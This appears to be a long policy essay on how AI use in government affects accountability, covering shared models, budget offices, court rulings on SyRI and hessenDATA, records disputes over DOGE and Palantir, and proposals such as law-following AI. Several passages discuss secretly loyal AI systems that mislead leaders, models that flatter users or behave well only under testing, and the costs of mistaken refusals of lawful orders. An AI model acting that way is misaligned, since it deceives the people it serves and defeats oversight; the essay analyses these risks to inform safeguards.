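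Suppose a tax office, a licensing board and a public bank all use the same model to score companies for risk. An engineer at the supplier changes the model to give firms with foreign donors higher scores. Over the next month, an environmental group's publishing company, which has foreign donors, faces an audit, waits longer for a permit and loses its loan. Each agency can truthfully say that it followed its usual procedure and never discussed the company with the others. A court that reviewed the audit would see one score and a reasonable explanation for it. The software update that led to all three outcomes may not appear in any of the agencies' files.

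The engineer might have done this deliberately or by mistake. The company suffers the same harm either way, and the agencies may be unable to tell which it was. If the agencies publish what the model measures and log every change to it, outsiders can examine the update as a decision, and the coordination becomes accountable.

### When every reviewer uses the same model

Shared models also weaken checks that depend on several people making separate judgements. Suppose that five reviewers must all agree before a welfare office stops a family's benefit, and that each wrongly approves the cut in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five make the same mistake is:

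0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0000003125

If five reviewers work independently and each is wrong in 5% of cases, all five will be wrong about the same case roughly three times in ten million. If they all rely on one model that is wrong in 5% of cases, they can all be wrong in every one of those cases. Among 100,000 families who should keep their benefits, five independent reviewers would almost certainly cut off nobody by mistake. Five reviewers who follow the same model could cut off 5,000, and each family's file would contain five approvals.

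Partial dependence is nearly as bad. If the reviewers use different models that share a flaw affecting 2% of cases, all five will still be wrong together in about 2% of cases, which means 2,000 families. Using several suppliers therefore helps only as far as their models make different mistakes, and models trained on similar text may make the same ones.

Human reviewers are not fully independent either. They attend the same training, read the same summary and may fear the same manager, so the figure of three in ten million understates how often they would all fail together. An agency can measure this by giving its reviewers or models the same test cases and counting how often they fail on the same ones. That number would be more useful to an auditor than each model's accuracy.

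The health department's adoption of ChatGPT and the UAE's shared platform for agents make this kind of dependence possible, but neither shows that it has caused harm. In security, Forethought imagines officers who all consult the same AI adviser. Someone who hacked the adviser could use it to tell each officer that the others already supported a coup, and the officers might comply because they believed it.

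### Should officials be able to resist?

Resistance by officials, treated so far as a protection, can also frustrate democracy. Voters who elect a government to build more homes can fairly complain if planners who dislike the policy delay it for four years. Officials can also use their discretion to deceive elected leaders. A tool that compared the Robodebt proposal with the earlier legal advice might have alerted Cabinet to what officials had left out.

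The US Supreme Court has made a stronger claim for presidential control, observing that only the president and vice-president are "elected by the entire Nation". Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* explains that voters can remove a president who controls an agency but not the head of an independent one. Rozenshtein says that, by this reasoning, a proxy that applied the president's wishes to every permit would make government more democratic, a conclusion he calls absurd. He thinks independent professionals and expert dissent may be what protects Americans from tyranny. O'Keefe and colleagues, who include Rozenshtein, are more cautious and accept that reasonable people disagree about how much bureaucratic friction is desirable.

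The democratic argument justifies obeying lawful orders that an elected leader has actually given. It does not justify obeying unlawful orders, because voters also elect the legislature that makes the law. It also gives only weak support for obeying a model's guess at what the leader wants. When a model infers a president's view on organic food labels from speeches about farming, neither the president nor the voters have considered the question. A civil servant who applies the statute may be following elected representatives' decisions more closely.

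This suggests treating delay and refusal differently. Much delay protects nobody, and a government that used AI to shorten it would serve the public better. Officials who refuse an unlawful order, or report it to an inspector or a legislature, protect the public whatever people think of the policy. AI could take over routine work without removing those protections if people stayed in the posts where an unlawful order would be most dangerous and had enough information to recognise one.

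### When the leader is misled

Greater control over officials may also leave a leader less informed. A model trained to predict what a president wants will tend to repeat the president's existing opinions. If the president believes a vaccine programme is wasteful, the model will give low scores to memos that defend it, including one that correctly predicts an outbreak. The leader then sees the whole government agreeing and may take this as evidence of being right. Niu makes a similar point about models that learn to flatter their users.

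A faulty model could do more damage in a government that has replaced the officials who would have questioned it. Forethought warns that an AI system secretly loyal to a leader could give the leader's opponents misleading advice. A system secretly loyal to someone else could mislead the leader just as easily, so even an ambitious leader has a selfish reason to keep independent advisers and buy AI systems from several suppliers.

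A leader's poor information is only a partial safeguard for everyone else. Many leaders have preferred flattery to accurate advice and stayed in power for years, and a leader who misunderstands the country can still order its agencies to act. Screening staff for loyalty leaves the leader even less informed, because employees who learn to be careful about what they type will also stop reporting that a policy has failed.

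## What legislatures, courts and the public can still see and stop

Officials who think software reads their messages are less likely to warn a legislator or a journalist, so people outside the executive have to find out more for themselves. To do that, a legislature needs information, time and expertise. A court needs a plaintiff with the right to sue, and the public needs records it can obtain and understand. AI affects these needs differently, and some checks have held much better than others.

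### Rival forecasts

In the early 1970s President Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had approved, a practice known as impoundment. People who had expected to receive the money sued, and Nixon lost every case but one in the appeals courts, according to the Tax Policy Center. But he had a good counterargument. Congress had no orderly way to add up its separate decisions on spending and tax, so spending might grow too large if the president could not withhold funds.

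Congress also depended on the executive for its figures. According to Brookings' *40th anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office*, Congress had no agency of its own to estimate what the president's proposals would cost, and members often distrusted what the executive told them. A July 1974 law addressed both weaknesses by creating a formal budget process and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). By CBO's account, this let Congress set its priorities independently of the president. The law also restricted impoundment. A president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and the spending goes ahead if Congress does not agree within 45 days (Joyce, 2024).

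A rival forecast makes it harder for a president to rely on a convenient assumption. In 1994 the Clinton administration said its health insurance plan would reduce the deficit by about $59 billion over six years. Clinton's party controlled Congress, but Congress's own forecaster, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimated that the plan would increase the deficit by $74 billion. That estimate was one of several reasons the plan never reached a vote in either chamber. In 2025 CBO estimated that President Trump's main tax and spending law would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The White House rejected CBO's analysis, and Congress passed the law anyway. CBO can also be badly wrong. It expected about twice as many people to use the Obama-era insurance marketplaces by 2016 as did. But it publishes its main assumptions, so legislators can see why two forecasts disagree.

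Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), created in 2010, produces the official forecast behind each budget, so the finance minister cannot choose a favourable one. However, it must assess the government's policies and may not examine alternatives. A US congressional committee can ask the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to cost a rival tax plan, while an opposition MP in Britain has to turn to a think tank or an open model such as PolicyEngine. The OBR also relies on government departments for much of the detailed modelling, though it checks their work.

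In September 2022 the British finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Investors sold government bonds, and he lost his job three weeks later. The missing forecast was only one cause of the sell-off, but in 2024 Parliament passed a law to ensure that the OBR assesses any very large tax or spending measure, whether or not the minister asks.

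Budget offices will find it harder to check forecasts based on simulated populations. They can rerun a household microsimulation if they have the survey data and the tax rules. To check a public consultation simulated with an AI model, they would need the exact model, the prompts and a record of every run, because a ministry could run the simulation 20 times and publish the result that best supports its policy. American law entitles the Congressional Budget Office to data from federal agencies, but an agency that rents a model from a supplier may not have a copy to hand over.

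### Expertise and money

Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy argues in the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance* that power will shift further towards the executive unless the other branches can use similar technology. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), which reports on a meeting of officials from 23 parliaments, gives a preliminary estimate that 88% of parliaments already use AI. The US House of Representatives announced in 2025 that up to 6,000 of its staff would get Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

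These figures measure access more than oversight. De Vrieze's examples include transcribing debates, sorting public submissions and managing schedules, which save time but don't help a committee test a ministry's fraud model. The IPU also found that AI use in parliaments is often informal and undeclared, and is growing faster than the rules for it.

Congress has also given up some of its technical expertise. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 permanent staff, to save roughly $20 million a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor, has since built up a science and technology team, and can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. In recent reports on DOGE, GAO found errors and misrepresentations in the tally of cancelled contracts, and little record of ethics training or financial disclosures for DOGE staff, according to FedScoop.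 Most of the contracts had been cancelled long before GAO reported its findings.

Legislatures can also refuse to fund a programme. In 2003 Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching for patterns across many databases. The office in charge closed, but Congress let some of the research continue for foreign intelligence, and parts of it moved to other agencies.

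AI could weaken legislatures' power to refuse funding by making programmes cheaper. A minister who wants 2,000 analysts at $150,000 each needs $300 million a year, which legislators will notice and can refuse. If software reduces the team to 20 people, their salaries cost $3 million, and the minister may be able to pay for them and the software from an existing budget. For example, DOGE did not need a new appropriation to run summaries of humanities grants through ChatGPT.

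A legislature's control of spending also depends on the executive spending the money that the legislature approves. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. Fewer than 45 days remained in the financial year, which meant that much of the money would expire before the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 required him to release it. The following month the Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion while a lawsuit over the money continued. It found that the 1974 law probably prevents private groups from suing to make a president spend money.

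Congress has also lost most of its power to protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled its 90-year-old precedent in *Humphrey's Executor* and exempted only the Federal Reserve. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that the agencies' powers still exist and "have just been reassigned to the President". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) interprets the ruling as an attempt to make government easier to understand, because voters will know whom to blame. But voters can know that the president is responsible without knowing what thousands of officials and AI systems have done.

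### Who can sue

A plaintiff in an American federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. This requirement, called standing, keeps judges from deciding general political complaints. It also makes hidden uses of data hard to challenge, as plaintiffs who suspected secret surveillance found in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how the rule applies to a false match. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared its customers' names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. It used only first and last names, so it marked thousands of innocent people as possible matches. The class action covered 8,185 of them. The Supreme Court allowed damages over the false alerts only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses. The rest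 had the same false alert in their files, but the Court held that an alert nobody outside the company had seen was not a concrete injury.

The case involved a private company and past harm, while someone who wants to stop a government programme can rely on a serious risk of future harm. Still, a false link in a government database may go unnoticed for years until an agency uses it. The person then gains standing to sue, but may already have lost a benefit or the chance to vote.

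A case can also become moot, meaning that there is no longer a dispute for the court to decide. An agency can exploit this by withdrawing a decision whenever a plaintiff looks likely to win. Australia's welfare department tried something similar when it recalculated the first Robodebt challenger's debt as zero. In the federal personnel-data case, Judge Cote rejected a mootness argument because the government had failed to show that it would not repeat the conduct. If courts always dismissed such cases, an agency could keep using an unlawful system on everyone who had not sued.

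### What counts as a reason

In court, the duty to give reasons often matters more than any rule about technology. An American agency must normally defend a decision on the grounds it gave at the time. A court can check whether those grounds are lawful and whether the evidence supports them, even if the judge knows little about the subject.

AI makes it easy to produce reasons that have little to do with how a decision was made. A system might refuse a disability claim because the applicant resembles people officials refused in the past, then generate a paragraph citing insufficient medical evidence. That paragraph might satisfy a judge while hiding the real basis. Caputo accepts this danger but points out that officials also rationalise their decisions afterwards, often without knowing it. He adds that many people now receive only a form letter. A letter that identified the missing medical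 report and said where to send it would be an improvement, provided someone had checked it against the file.

When a vendor keeps its method secret, even the agency using it can be unable to explain its own decisions. Houston's school district used scores from a private company's software to help decide which teachers to dismiss, but the company kept its method secret and the district could not check the results. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to take their claim of unfair process to trial. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

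### Relief after the fact

Courts usually act after a decision has been made, and automation increases the harm an agency can do before a court rules. If an office wrongly stops ten people's benefits a week and a case takes 40 weeks, 400 people will have lost benefits by the time of the ruling. If the office uses software to handle 50 times as many cases at the same error rate, that number rises to 20,000. Some of them may also have lost their homes, a loss that back payments cannot fully repair.

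Judges must also decide how much to undo. If they cancel every decision a faulty system made, millions of people whose decisions were correct could be left waiting for new ones. If they only tell the agency to fix the system, people it has already harmed may get nothing. Caputo suggests that sending the matter back to the agency without cancelling everything may often be better, but thinks cancellation may be necessary when a system has routinely refused eligible people.

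In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court further restricted relief by ruling that judges generally may not issue injunctions that protect people who did not sue. Plaintiffs can still bring class actions or ask a court to set aside an agency's action, as they did successfully in the SAVE case, though the Supreme Court later suspended the ruling in their favor.

Automation also has one advantage, which is that a court order changing a shared algorithm improves every later decision, whereas an appeal that corrects one biased official's decision may not change how that official decides the next case.

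### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

Two European courts went further and ruled on whether the data systems themselves had a proper legal basis. The first, The Hague District Court, decided a case about System Risk Indication (SyRI) on 5 February 2020. The Dutch government used SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

A group of public bodies asked the social affairs minister to approve a project. They then sent records to an intermediary, which replaced names with codes, linked the files and ran a risk model. The law allowed 17 broad categories of data, including work, housing, education, debts and benefits. If the model flagged someone, the intermediary decoded that person's records and passed them to the ministry for further analysis. The ministry could then report the person as worth investigating. Nobody had to tell residents that the system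 had processed their records.

Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued. Dutch law allows organisations to sue in the public interest, so they did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with that right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. The court put particular weight on whether the legislation struck a fair balance between catching fraud and protecting privacy.

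The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could help. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. The court therefore could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated against poor people or immigrants, and residents could not defend themselves against a risk report. The judges held that the legislation was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion, and declared that it had no binding force. They did not need to prove that SyRI was inaccurate or biased to reach this ruling.

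The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. But the ruling did not forbid record linkage or cover the tax authority's separate risk model, which was at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal. Parliament later passed another law on data sharing by public bodies, aimed mainly at organised and financial crime. Critics had called a draft "Super SyRI", and the law took effect in 2025.

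### The German ruling on police data analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police data analysis on 16 February 2023. The state of Hesse had used a system called hessenDATA, built on Palantir's Gotham software, since 2017. Officers used it thousands of times a year to search linked police databases for connections between people, places and events. These databases hold data on victims, witnesses and acquaintances as well as suspects. Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar analysis but was not yet using it.

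Journalists, lawyers and activists challenged both laws, with support from the Society for Civil Rights, a litigation group. The court let them contest the laws directly, without evidence that the police had searched for them, because people seldom learn of such searches. The challengers invoked informational self-determination, the right to decide how others use one's personal data, which the court had derived from the constitution in a 1983 case about the census.

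The judges applied a proportionality test. They reasoned that linking old records can produce new knowledge about a person, so an analysis can be a serious intrusion even if the police collected every record lawfully. How serious it is depends on the amount and kind of data and on the method of analysis. If the police can search almost anything with any method, the law may allow the analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when facts point to a specific danger. A legislature can set a lower threshold if it restricts the data and the method. For example, a search for patterns in the locations of burglaries intrudes less than a profile of everyone a suspect has met.

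Both laws failed because they let the police use the software to prevent a list of serious crimes without requiring signs of a specific danger, and they set almost no limits on the data or the method. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its system under temporary restrictions until the end of September 2023. Hesse amended its law that summer, and its police kept the Palantir software. Bavaria passed its own law in 2024, and the Society for Civil Rights challenged it in 2025.

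Neither court needed to understand any code. The Dutch judges objected that the government had kept the model secret, and the German judges objected that legislators had let the police set their own limits. Both rulings left legislatures free to authorise data analysis again under stricter rules. But each came about six years after the system or its legal basis was introduced. American judges have often acted within weeks or months, though mostly through temporary orders that higher courts could suspend.

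### Inventories and transparency records

Members of the public cannot challenge a system they have never heard of, so some governments publish lists of the AI they use. The US government's 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, including 445 that agencies classed as "high-impact". In it, the health department disclosed the two Palantir tools that screened grants and job descriptions for conflicts with Trump's orders. But the inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and the number of entries can mislead, because one could be a meeting transcriber and another a system that affects millions of benefit claims.

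*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between making AI visible and giving people a way to challenge it. It suggests four questions for any policy: who is affected, what harm officials track, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct a mistake. An inventory covers at best the first two.

The federal government has required AI inventories since 2020, and in 2024 it added duties to notify people about AI and let them opt out. The Trump administration's replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals but dropped the notice and opt-out duties. People can still appeal in principle, but may not know there is an AI decision to appeal. Gaikwad and colleagues found a similar gap in North Carolina, where a state framework tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but says that it creates no enforceable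 right. They warn that publishing inventories could win public trust before anyone has a binding way to contest a decision, though they present this as a risk that still needs testing.

Britain's algorithmic transparency records contain more detail. An outside expert can learn a lot from those for Splink and PolicyEngine, and the PolicyEngine record includes the Treasury's disappointing test results. But government policy rather than statute requires the records, departments write their own, and sensitive uses can be exempt. By January 2025, almost a year after the records became compulsory for central departments, the government had published only 33.

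People can use freedom-of-information requests to obtain documents that a department has not published. In December 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal assessment of software that helps the Department for Work and Pensions choose which claims for Universal Credit advances to investigate. The assessment had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet tested for bias by race, sex or religion. It said that a human official always made the final decision, but officials would review only the people whom the software had selected.

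### The fight over DOGE and Palantir records

The US Freedom of Information Act avoids most of the standing problem, because anyone can ask for a record and sue if an agency refuses. But requesters can get only documents that exist. An agency may withhold trade secrets and some law enforcement records, and a supplier's model may not count as an agency record.

The Act also applies only to agencies, which is the issue in the main lawsuit over DOGE's records. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked for documents from DOGE's first months. The administration replied that DOGE is exempt because it is an advisory body to the president. Courts have traditionally decided such cases by asking whether a White House unit has substantial independent authority or only gives advice.

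To answer that, a judge needs facts about what DOGE did. Judge Christopher Cooper ordered the government to supply documents, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court held that his order was too broad. An appeals court later allowed more limited fact-finding, including sworn testimony from Amy Gleason, DOGE's acting administrator. On 13 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review that decision (Kunzelman, 2026, *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records*). According to Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute*, the question is whether CREW may gather this evidence at all.

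The government argues that such inquiries intrude on the confidentiality of presidential advisers. Presidents need candid advice, and advisers might hold back if any group could question them under oath. CREW says that public evidence already shows DOGE "wielding enormous independent authority across the federal government". The ruling on the humanities grants supports CREW, since Judge McMahon found that DOGE officials had made the decisions. If the government wins, a president could avoid disclosure by giving power to a unit that calls itself advisory, and outsiders would struggle to get evidence of the unit's real power. DOGE's temporary organisation has already ended, so a victory for CREW would come too late to affect its work.

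The dispute over Palantir is at an earlier stage. On 21 April 2026, American Oversight (2026), another watchdog group, sued the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration. It had asked for their contracts and communications with Palantir and their policies on sharing sensitive data with the company, but according to American Oversight, none had produced any records. The documents could help to settle whether agencies are using Palantir's software to combine Americans' records, which critics allege and the company denies. Agencies are often slow to answer harmless requests too, so their failure to respond is not evidence of a secret database.

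### Could AI make government easier to scrutinise?

Caputo argues that AI could make government both more capable and easier to oversee. In his account, American government has needed expert agencies to handle complex problems since it began to regulate railways in the 19th century, but courts, legislators and voters cannot follow what the experts do. The law therefore requires agencies to keep records and follow procedures, but these have become so long that they hide decisions too. A recent revision of one air pollution limit took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

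A language model can read all 700,000 comments, group them by subject and show which objections the agency ignored. Congressional staff could also use it to ask questions about the whole record behind a rule. They might ask how the estimated benefits would change if the agency valued future lives differently, then have the model find the page where the agency chose its value. Auditors could use a system to check every decision in a benefits programme instead of the few that people could check themselves.

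Some scrutiny scales well without AI. If an agency's error rate is around 10%, an auditor who examines 400 randomly chosen decisions can estimate it to within about three percentage points. The same sample size is enough whether the agency made 10,000 decisions or ten million, so oversight need not grow as fast as automation. But the auditor must be able to open the files and draw the sample, because a sample picked by the agency could misrepresent its error rate.

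Caputo's argument therefore depends most on access to data and models. He wants contracts to guarantee audit rights, and courts to be able to inspect trade secrets under confidentiality orders. In the SyRI, DOGE and Palantir disputes, judges and watchdogs lacked documents, so a faster way to read them would not have helped. In national security, most overseers would not get the documents in any case.

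Caputo's argument also depends on independent auditors with enough technical skill. An agency that runs the chatbot explaining its own proposal could make the benefits prominent and the drawbacks hard to find. Overseers who use the same model as the agency may miss the same mistakes. Caputo acknowledges that his proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with the complexity of the systems. Frequent model changes could also make auditing expensive. A $1 million audit of a system that makes ten million decisions costs ten cents per decision, but if the agency changes the model every month and each version needs a new audit, the annual bill is $12 million.

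Auditors could also measure the wrong thing. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that many bad outcomes occur when a system works as designed. He imagines a city whose software sends more police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra officers record more crime, which seems to confirm the software's prediction. This system might pass an audit of accuracy, because the mistake was in the goal that officials set before the software made any decisions. To find the mistake, overseers would have to see that goal and the options officials rejected.

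Better tools will not help if legislators prefer not to scrutinise the government. Some find that oversight hurts them politically, or would rather blame an agency for an unpopular result. Members of a governing party may also want to protect their leader. British MPs, for example, voted against requiring a review of how ending the two-child limit affected poverty, though they could have required one without AI.

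## Rules and system designs meant to limit misuse

Audits and lawsuits usually come after the harm. Governments and AI developers can also try to prevent misuse through how they share data, train models, buy software and write laws. The important questions about any such safeguard are which step towards concentrated power it blocks, who can switch it off, and what evidence shows that it works.

### Estonia's logged queries

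Estonian agencies have queried one another's records through an exchange called X-Road since 2001. Nortal, a technology company, describes how this works when an agency needs someone's registered address. The agency's case system passes the request to its security server, which signs, encrypts and sends it over the internet to a matching server at the population register. That server checks who is asking, fetches the address and returns it by the same route. Both sides keep a time-stamped log of the exchange, and no central copy remains.

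Citizens can inspect part of this record through the Data Tracker, a service that shows them which organisation looked at their data, when and why (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2020). However, according to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, the state supplies only a common protocol, and the owner of each database must build the connection.

X-Road makes it harder to search people's records secretly, because no single office holds everything and both ends log each query. But a log doesn't show whether a query was lawful. In January 2024 Estonia opened a new Enforcement Register, through which agencies could ask banks for account data. ERR News' *Justice chancellor* reported that every agency with access to the older systems automatically received access to the new one. Nobody had issued the regulation that should have governed the register, and nobody outside the agencies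 checked how they used it.

Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who reviews whether the state follows the constitution, found that agencies had made tens of thousands of queries in 14 months. The office's *2024/2025 Overview of the Chancellor of Justice of Estonia Activities* (2026) says the laws were too ambiguous to give agencies a clear right to bank statements. The queries concerned far fewer people. Maris Lauri, a former justice minister, told ERR News that an official who doesn't know where someone banks asks eight or nine banks at once, and that requests for full statements are rare. Still, the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, had obtained about 2,000 statements without authority, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. One bank, LHV, counted 1,289 of its clients' statements since 2020 and demanded €247 million in damages from the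 unit, according to Baltic News' *LHV demanding damages of €247 million from FIU over banking data access*.

The logs helped measure the problem after an inspector asked about it, but they did not prevent it. The executive can also weaken the system without changing X-Road, by connecting a new database before anyone has written its rules. Some queries stay hidden from citizens, sometimes for good reason, since a suspect who sees one may move the money. In March 2026 the finance ministry planned to tell people about the Financial Intelligence Unit's bank queries five years after they were made, according to Estonia News.

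### New Zealand's closed laboratory

New Zealand keeps joined records in one place but restricts what people can do with them. Stats NZ, the national statistics office, runs the Integrated Data Infrastructure, which links records on health, education, benefits, justice, income and housing, according to its *Data in the IDI March 2026* (2026). Officials remove names and other direct identifiers before researchers see the data.

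Suppose a researcher wants to know whether children in damp rented homes go to hospital more often. She must first pass referee checks and complete confidentiality training, and the Government Statistician or a delegate must approve the project as research in the public interest. She then works in a secure data laboratory, on computers with no outside connection, and sees only the datasets her project needs. Staff must check each table before releasing it to her. The rules require small numbers to be hidden and the rest to be randomly rounded to a multiple of three, so 14 children might appear as 12 or 15. The Social Investment Agency calls these controls the "Five Safes": safe people, projects, settings, data and output. Researchers who break the rules can lose access and face prosecution, according to NZIER, an economics consultancy.

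These rules stop the government from using joined records to act against a named person. A minister could learn that damp homes harm children, but not which family to investigate. Parliament could change the rules by statute, and the public has to trust the statistics office, which handles identities when it links the files.

The best-known failures happened outside the laboratory. In 2017 the Privacy Commissioner found that the social development ministry was demanding excessive personal detail about people who used charities' services. In 2025 an official inquiry into allegations that census forms were misused criticised the safeguards that Stats NZ and other agencies applied when outside organisations handled personal data. Both cases show that the laboratory's rules protect only the data inside it, though neither is evidence that a researcher broke into it. The design also doesn't help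 a welfare office that has to decide an individual claim immediately.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Restrictions on data do little if a leader can replace officials with software that obeys any order. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in sensitive government roles should serve their superiors but refuse to break the law for them. The law would bar agents without this safeguard from those roles, much as it bars many people with criminal convictions from the FBI. This would counter singular loyalty, in which a system obeys one leader instead of the law.

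In one example, a prison warden punishes a prisoner for disrespect by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages his sight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent running the prison did the same thing, there might be nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, it deceived the medical staff, and the state may be immune. A law-following agent would refuse to forge the note, so the prisoner would keep his sight and would not need to sue.

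#### Whose reading of the law?

An agent that relied only on its own legal judgement might reach conclusions that no court would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer that the agent predict what a court would decide, provided it does not count on bribing the judge or receiving a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court.

The president's lawyers interpret those rules, and their interpretations can bind the whole executive branch. If AI agents had to accept these interpretations, a president could get them to carry out an order by finding a lawyer to call it legal. If Congress let agents reject them, it might intrude on the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open. They also worry about giving judges too much power, because one judge's ruling could change every agent's behaviour at once. They suggest that panels of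 judges chosen at random from across the country hear such disputes.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether an AI agent should follow a statute's wording or its purpose. The answer could have mattered in the dispute over taxpayers' addresses. Congress had individual suspects in mind, but an appeals court thought the statute's wording probably allowed the agreement with ICE.

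A sensible starting point would be to prohibit AI agents from a few clearly defined acts, such as forging evidence or disobeying a court order, and to send uncertain cases to a lawyer outside the chain of command. Even then, mistaken refusals could be a serious problem. Suppose agents receive a million orders, of which 100 are unlawful. If they refuse 95% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones, they block 95 unlawful orders and about 10,000 lawful ones. Supervisors would soon get used to overriding refusals, including the justified ones. If agents mistakenly refused only one in 10,000 lawful orders, about half of all refusals would be justified, and supervisors would have reason to read them.

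Evidence that models can meet this standard is limited. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, but knowing the law doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that tests must go beyond legal tasks and measure whether systems uphold legal rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that AI agents may come to help make and enforce the law meant to restrain them. Whoever can retrain or replace a model can also remove its restraint, unless a statute forbids it and someone outside the agency checks.

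### Developers' own rules

AI companies already train models to refuse some requests. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, tells it not to help anyone, including Anthropic, to "concentrate power in illegitimate ways". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critical essay in the California Law Review, quotes this rule and notes the constitution's comparison with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The January 2026 version tells Claude to judge legitimacy by asking whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or other checks can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly. One of its few absolute prohibitions is on helping a group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society.

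OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company's models should never facilitate severe harms, including crimes against humanity and mass surveillance. It also rules out using them to erode participation in civic life. It gives less guidance than Anthropic's document on how to tell legitimate uses of power from illegitimate ones. In April 2026, OpenAI promised to "resist the potential of this technology to consolidate power", according to TokenFeed's *OpenAI publishes principles for a future it is building*.

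These rules could block the same step as law-following AI, but the companies can rewrite them. Zvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution does not say who must approve changes. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as a tool for training a model, not a source of legal liability. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that these include the models Anthropic supplied to the Defense Department. Claude refused some government tasks during the dispute with the Pentagon, so training can restrain a government user, but those refusals are poor evidence of how Claude would respond to an attempted coup.

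#### A private veto?

A company that trains a model to refuse an elected government's orders seems to give itself a veto that no voter approved. A writer for Lawfare asks where Anthropic gets the authority to write anything called a constitution. OpenAI has a similar worry about its own role. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says that letting models choose which instructions to obey, based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

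O'Keefe and colleagues reply that legal limits are more legitimate than a company's values, because legislators enact them, courts interpret them and voters can change them. They cite the anger in 2024 when Gemini, which Google had tuned to produce diverse images, drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. A model that refuses to forge a warrant does not impose anyone's politics in this way. If Congress required the refusal, any veto would belong to Congress.

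This answers the objection to law-following AI better than the objection to Anthropic's broader rule. A leader who controls the legislature may be able to concentrate power lawfully, and a law-following system would help the leader do it. A model trained to recognise illegitimate power might refuse, but its developer would then be overruling the legislature as well as the leader. Few people would want a company to do that over a disputed tax law, but many more would accept it if soldiers were about to shoot protesters. That is a reason to keep such rules narrow and to publish them before a government buys the model.

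### Suppliers and inspectors

Governments can write similar limits into their contracts. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, so that one company's hidden instructions cannot control the whole force. It also wants to prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. Its proposed audits would examine a model's training data and training code, since a model with a secret loyalty might behave perfectly in a test.

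Using independent suppliers can help in ordinary decisions too. Suppose two models decide the same 100,000 benefit claims and each is wrong in 5% of cases, with independent errors. They disagree on 9,500 claims, which go to an official, and both make the same mistake on 250, compared with 5,000 mistakes from one model alone. However, the office pays for two systems, and almost a tenth of claimants wait longer. If the models share flaws, the second one catches fewer mistakes but costs the same.

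Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses an order, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic would not drop its limits. Using several suppliers therefore protects the public best when the law puts the same limits in every contract. Under US purchasing guidance issued in April 2025, agencies should avoid depending on one vendor. But the executive also uses purchasing rules to advance its own priorities. A July 2025 order by President Trump requires language models bought by federal agencies to avoid what he calls ideological bias, including DEI.

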